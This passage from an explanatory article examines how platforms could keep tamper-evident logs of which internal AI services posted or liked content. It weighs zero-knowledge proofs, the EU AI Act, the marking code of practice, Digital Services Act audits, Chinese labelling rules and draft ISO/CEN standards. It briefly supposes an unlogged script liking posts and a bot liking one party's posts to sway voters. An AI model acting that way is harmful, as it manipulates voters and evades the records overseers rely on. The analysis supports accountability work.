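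The proof should also reveal how many likes and how many political posts it covered, because the statement would be true but worthless if the classifier had flagged nothing. If the human readers overruled the classifier on some posts, they could sign their decisions, and the proof could check those signatures too.

Most of the work would be proving that the classifier ran correctly. A month of likes covers two million posts, or 100 million tokens at 50 tokens a post. At FlashProve's rate of about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, one GPU would need about ten and a half days, and a classifier could be far smaller than that model. This amount of computing looks manageable, though nobody has built the system. Even then, the proof would not cover the like that the old script made without logging it.

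These kinds of access work best together. The public log prevents Harbour from changing its account of events later, the auditor can look for missing routes, researchers can debate what "political" means, and outsiders can use a proof to check claims about entries they shouldn't read.

### What the AI Act requires in December 2026

No law or standard considered here clearly requires a platform to keep a tamper-evident record of which of its own systems produced each post or like.

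Article 12 of the EU's AI Act looks the most promising because it requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. But it has no rule against tampering, and Zhao points out that it doesn't specify who should write the logs.

It isn't yet in force either, because the EU postponed it in July in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. High-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

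Harbour's ferry replies and welcome likes are not on the list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. A program that liked one party's posts to sway voters might therefore have to keep logs from December 2027, but its owners would be unlikely to say that was its purpose.

Article 50's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They cover telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio, images, video and text. A like is none of these, so the marking rule doesn't apply to it. It is less clear whether a bot that likes someone's photograph is interacting with that person and so has to be identified as AI.

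### The code of practice on marking

Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to show that they comply with the rules on marking and labelling. Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared in June. It is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the Commission's web page.

Companies that sign the code must record in a file's metadata whether AI generated or altered the content, and they must digitally sign and time-stamp that information in a "tamper-evident" way. This works for images, audio, video and some documents. Plain text has no metadata, so the code relies on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the choice of words. The code exempts very short text from watermarking, and Freshfields puts the limit at 200 tokens. A ferry reply of about 20 tokens would need neither signed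 metadata nor a watermark.

Logging could fill that gap, and the code says it may suit text, but it is optional. Freshfields notes that the first draft had required logging "where necessary". Companies may also choose to name the model and its version in the metadata.

Some of the code's safeguards would conflict with a permanent log. For example, a company that chooses to log its AI's output must delete those logs as soon as they have served their purpose. Harbour could comply by deleting the text and its salt, as it would when a user asks for erasure.

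The code also leaves a gap for political posts. Article 50 requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Under the code, most companies that use this exception need a written review policy and a named person or company responsible, but they don't have to document each review. If Harbour published an unlabelled AI text about a candidate and said an editor had read it first, it might have no record that could support or contradict that claim.

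The code offers outsiders one useful tool, because companies that sign it must provide a way to check whether their AI produced a given piece of content. On request, users can download a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the content and the time. A journalist could keep this copy as evidence in case the company later changed its answer. The check would not identify the service or employee behind the post, and it would probably find nothing for a short reply.

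### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more access than the AI Act does. The Digital Services Act's strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram and X.

Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, and they can demand relevant data and enter its premises. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. If they couldn't examine something, their report has to explain why, much as Zhao's checker reports which record is missing. An auditor could examine a platform's own bots when checking whether the platform has met its duty to assess the risks its service creates. But the article doesn't require the platform to keep the log that the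 auditor would need.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a platform's algorithms work. It also gives vetted researchers access to internal data for studies of systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The detailed procedure for this access has been in force since October 2025. Another part of the article covers public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to it.

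Under Article 40, a platform can ask the regulator to change a data request on the grounds that it doesn't have the data. If it never recorded which service liked a post, researchers have no record to inspect. Access rights would be far more useful if platforms also had a duty to record the actions of the accounts they run.

### China's labelling rules

China's rules on AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate text, images, audio or video must add a visible label in many cases. They must also write the provider's name or code and a content number into the file's metadata. Platforms must look for this metadata and warn readers if they find it, if the user says the content is AI-generated, or if the platform detects signs that it is.

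If a user asks for content without the visible label, the service may supply it but has to keep a log for at least six months. This log covers what customers receive, and the rules don't require it to be tamper-evident. The metadata can show which company's AI made a picture, but it doesn't have to show which internal service posted it or whether an employee gave the order. The rules don't cover likes because they are not generated content.

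### Two unfinished logging standards

Technical standards may eventually add detail to Article 12. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers event logging in AI systems. Its final ballot began on 28 August 2026, according to the project record that Zhao cites. Such ballots normally last eight weeks, so the standard could be published around the turn of the year.

The European draft is prEN 18229-1, which refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its content. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC circulated it for comment in May, and Zhao found it listed as "Under Approval" on 29 September. If the comment round goes well, they can skip the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they would then address the comments in the next version. An objection that the draft protects logs too weakly might therefore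 have no effect on the first edition.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a clause on protecting logs, which also covers privacy and the system's life cycle. The contents list shows that this clause shares a single page with several others, so it may have room for a sentence requiring tamper evidence, but hardly for rules about witnesses or independent records. The draft covers AI systems in every sector, so it is unlikely to mention likes or the accounts that users see.

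Sharif says the Agent Audit Trail meets the aims of ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, but he describes the first as a standard on life-cycle processes and the second as one on transparency. Both are about logging, so a platform shouldn't rely on his comparison.

Zhao asks standard setters to require that organisations name a second writer for every kind of action with serious consequences and routinely compare that writer's record with the agent's. None of these texts clearly contains such a requirement. For a social platform under suspicion, the standard would also have to bar the second writer from belonging to the platform.
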